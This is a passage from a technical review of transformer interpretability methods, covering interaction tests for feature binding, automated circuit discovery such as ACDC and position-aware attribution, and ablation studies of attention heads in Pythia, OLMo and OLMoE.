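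The four runs show that something in the model uses the features jointly. To test whether a candidate head is involved, a researcher can repeat the runs with the head's output held at its average. If the interaction shrinks for matching pairs but not for mismatched ones, the head probably helps to join the features.

Varying features, not just heads, is also important. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that the effect of removing one component can depend on whether another is present. Suppose either of two heads can supply the same information. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model scores 1 with both heads, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, so the interaction is $I = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. This large interaction shows that the heads can replace each other, but it doesn't show that either one joins features.

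For a split word, the experiment would cross two first pieces with two last pieces. Let $y$ be how far the residual stream at the last piece points towards the vector for "table". These numbers are invented:

| | Ends in "ble" | Ends in "xi" |
|---|---|---|
| **Begins with "ta"** | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| **Begins with "no"** | 0.35 | 0.10 |

If the pieces contributed separately, "ta" with "ble" would score $0.30 + 0.35 - 0.10 = 0.55$. The actual score is 0.90, so the interaction is the difference, 0.35. Measuring the interaction once after the attention heads and again after the MLP would help show where the pieces are joined. If the heads only gather the pieces, the interaction should be close to zero after the heads and appear after the MLP. Replacing a piece is better than deleting it, because deletion shifts the other tokens' positions.

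Two image patches could each contain half of a curve. Rotating a patch's contents, as in the experiments on continuity heads, breaks its half of the curve but keeps the same pixels. The researcher would measure a feature for the whole curve at the receiving patch with both halves intact, with one rotated and with both rotated. Halves of two different curves would serve as the mismatched pair. The researcher should keep the rest of the picture the same, because every patch can attend to every other. Finding a feature for the whole curve is the hardest step, since images have no equivalent of the single-token word "table".

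### Automated searches for connections

Path patching by hand is slow because even a small model has thousands of connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues count 80,581 between the attention heads and MLPs of Pythia-410M. Two kinds of automated search can cover all the connections in a model.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a method from 2023, starts with the whole network and tries to remove one connection at a time. It replaces the information on a connection $e$ with its value from an altered input and leaves the connection out if

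$$\text{KL}\left(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{C \setminus \{e\}}\right) < \tau$$

The KL divergence measures how much the reduced network's predictions differ from the full model's, $C$ is the set of remaining connections, and $\tau$ is a threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller but less accurate circuit.

Attribution patching estimates these effects without making each change. If $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are a component's outputs on the normal and altered inputs, and $M$ is the measure of success, the estimated effect of its connection to component $v$ is

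$$(z_u^* - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v M$$

The gradient $\nabla_v M$ shows how $M$ responds to small changes in the input to $v$. Estimates based on it are quick to compute but less reliable for large changes, because they treat the response as linear.

Neither method measures whether the model uses two pieces jointly. Removing either connection hurts the result if an MLP needs both "ta" and "ble", but it may also hurt the result if the two pieces contribute separately. ACDC can also miss a head when two heads carry the same piece, because the search can discard whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.

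Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how much the results of such searches vary. They had five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in the input, much as an induction head does. Each input contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. The researchers chose the words from one of four frequency bands or from all four together, and ran the search on three samples for each model and condition, which produced 75 circuits.

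The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and contained different connections. However, connections found in only one frequency band also helped the model with words from other bands. In the four larger models, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits. The researchers conclude that ACDC picks one of many circuits that do the same job.

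To check that the tests could detect a real difference, researchers trained small models on a task with two rules, one for copying from the text and one for recalling a memorised pair. In six of these models, ablations had shown that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

Circuit evaluation methods can hide such variation. Many studies keep all of a head's outgoing connections if the search selected any of them. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

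Even if a search finds different connections for words and idioms, the model may still use one mechanism for both. A better way to test whether the same heads join words, years and idioms would be to check whether the connections found for words also work for idioms.

The choice of method also matters. In the Pythia models larger than 160M, circuits found by one version of attribution patching recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. Earlier comparisons had favoured attribution patching, so neither method is clearly better in general.

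Both methods usually give each connection a single score for the whole text, a particular problem for composition heads. A head that brings "ta" to "ble" does so at one position and may do something unrelated elsewhere. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two ways in which this hides important connections:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Total |
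|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important at one position, with opposite effects elsewhere | 100 | −60 | −39 | 0 | 1 |
| Important at one position only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Slightly useful everywhere | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 |

In this invented example, the total ranks the third connection above the other two. Haklay and colleagues measured the effect of cancellation on the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small. Preventing scores of opposite sign from cancelling changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%. Using different samples of sentences with the same scoring method changed only 3.9%.

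Their solution scores every connection separately at each position and splits each link between two positions into query, key and value connections. To score a key, for example, the method replaces that key, recalculates the head's softmax and output exactly, and uses a gradient only to estimate the effect of the changed output. This should also help with induction heads, where a nearly saturated softmax makes the gradient with respect to the key misleadingly small.

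Position-aware circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude fewer connections on a task where the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt. They were also smaller at the same accuracy on the Mary and John sentences and on a test of gender bias.

Scores by position are hard to average over sentences of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each sentence into labelled spans, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each span. They treat "Black Plague" as one span in the same role as "war". This would hide the step in which a head joins "Black" with "Plague", so a search for composition heads needs a separate span for each piece. When a language model proposed the spans for the year task, it put all four digits of the starting year together. The resulting small circuits were less accurate than those from spans that separated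 the first two digits from the last two.

### Heads that look right but may not matter

Two studies by the same author show how far an attention pattern can be trusted. For induction, it worked well. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, first looks for heads whose output varies with the text, using the participation ratio:

$$PR = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

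The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of a matrix of the head's outputs over many inputs. The ratio is about 1 if the head always writes in the same direction and higher if it writes in many directions. Xu sums the ratio over training.

This measure identifies specialised heads but not their jobs, so the next step selects heads by their attention pattern. For induction, a head has to attend to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as it would if it spread its attention evenly. The last step sets these heads' outputs to zero and compares the result with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The table shows accuracy on repeated random tokens in three models with about a billion active parameters:

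| Model | Heads removed | Before | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

In all three models, removing the induction heads nearly eliminated correct answers. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads did the same, which fits the K-composition circuit. The evidence is weaker for OLMoE, where removing random heads had almost as large an effect. Accuracy was also very low before any heads were removed. OLMo answered only 20 of the 2,000 test sequences correctly, or 1%.

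Comparison with a single random set of heads can be unreliable, because the effect of removal can vary widely between sets. In a test on a wider set of heads in Pythia 1B, Xu drew nine random sets for comparison. The intact model's accuracy was 4.05%, and accuracy after removing a random set ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%.

Xu also trained a model with 51 million parameters six times to retrieve a codeword. In one run, removing four heads from the first layer lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%. The drops from removing each head separately added up to only 37 points, compared with 69 for removing all four together, so the heads partly made up for one another. Xu concludes that different runs use different heads, but the results are less clear. In another run, removing the heads in the same four positions did as much damage as removing the heads Xu had identified for that run. The randomly chosen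 heads removed for comparison in that run came only from later layers, so perhaps removing any four first-layer heads would have been as harmful.

The follow-up study, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), found much less agreement between a head's attention pattern and its effect on the task. It tested the same three billion-parameter models on four tasks that combine several steps: the Mary and John sentences, choosing a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. For each task, Xu selected the five heads that best fitted an expected attention pattern and replaced their outputs with averages. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average change after removing random heads in brackets. The comparison used one random set for the city task and ten for each of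 the others.

| Heads selected for | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover pattern | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−1) |
| S-Inhibition pattern | −33 (−4) | −32 (−7) | +1 (−11) |
| Later year | −69 (0) | −1 (0) | −5 (0) |
| Next in sequence | −38 (−21) | −81 (−58) | −2 (−21) |
| Person's city | +37 (−8) | −27 (+6) | −9 (−6) |

In five of these 15 cases, removing the selected heads raised accuracy or lowered it by no more than two points. In four more, it lowered accuracy by less than twice as much as removing random heads did. Only six cases clearly support the idea that heads with the expected pattern matter for accuracy. In OLMo's sequence task, where all five selected heads were in the first layer, removing random heads lowered accuracy by 58 points.

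However, accuracy can miss an effect. Removing the S-Inhibition candidates from OLMoE left its accuracy unchanged but reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. Removing the later-year heads from OLMo cut the corresponding lead by 1.98, which a test of accuracy alone would also have missed.

Redundancy can also make a group of heads look unimportant when it is removed alone. Xu classifies the Name Mover candidates in Pythia as heads that merely accompany the right answer, because removing them raised accuracy by 7 points. But removing both these and the S-Inhibition candidates cut accuracy by 53 points, while removing only the S-Inhibition candidates cut it by 33. The Name Mover candidates therefore matter when the S-Inhibition candidates are missing.

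Removing five heads from Pythia unexpectedly raised its accuracy on the city task by 37 points. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token, and Xu suggests that their output interfered with the answer. Excluding such heads from the selection produced a new group, and removing that group lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same filter failed in OLMo, where some of the heads that attended mainly to the first token helped the model answer correctly. Xu therefore recommends removing each candidate separately as well as removing the whole group. The separate effects don't add up to the group's effect. Removing any one of the five Pythia heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, which would total at least 65 points, but accuracy started at 49% and could rise by at most 51.

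Xu emphasises that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same most important group of heads with the same size of effect. This is a weak claim, because effect sizes would almost always differ. Previous-token heads were the most important group in five of the 12 combinations, including three of the four with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models in general depend on previous-token heads, but the evidence so far comes from only this model.

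The city task may also be a weaker test of binding than it seems. Its prompts have the form "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. Alice lives in", so the last sentence repeats the start of an earlier one. A model could complete it by induction if it matched "Alice" as well as "lives in". This would help explain why previous-token heads mattered most in OLMo and OLMoE. Asking "Who lives in Paris?" would remove this shortcut.
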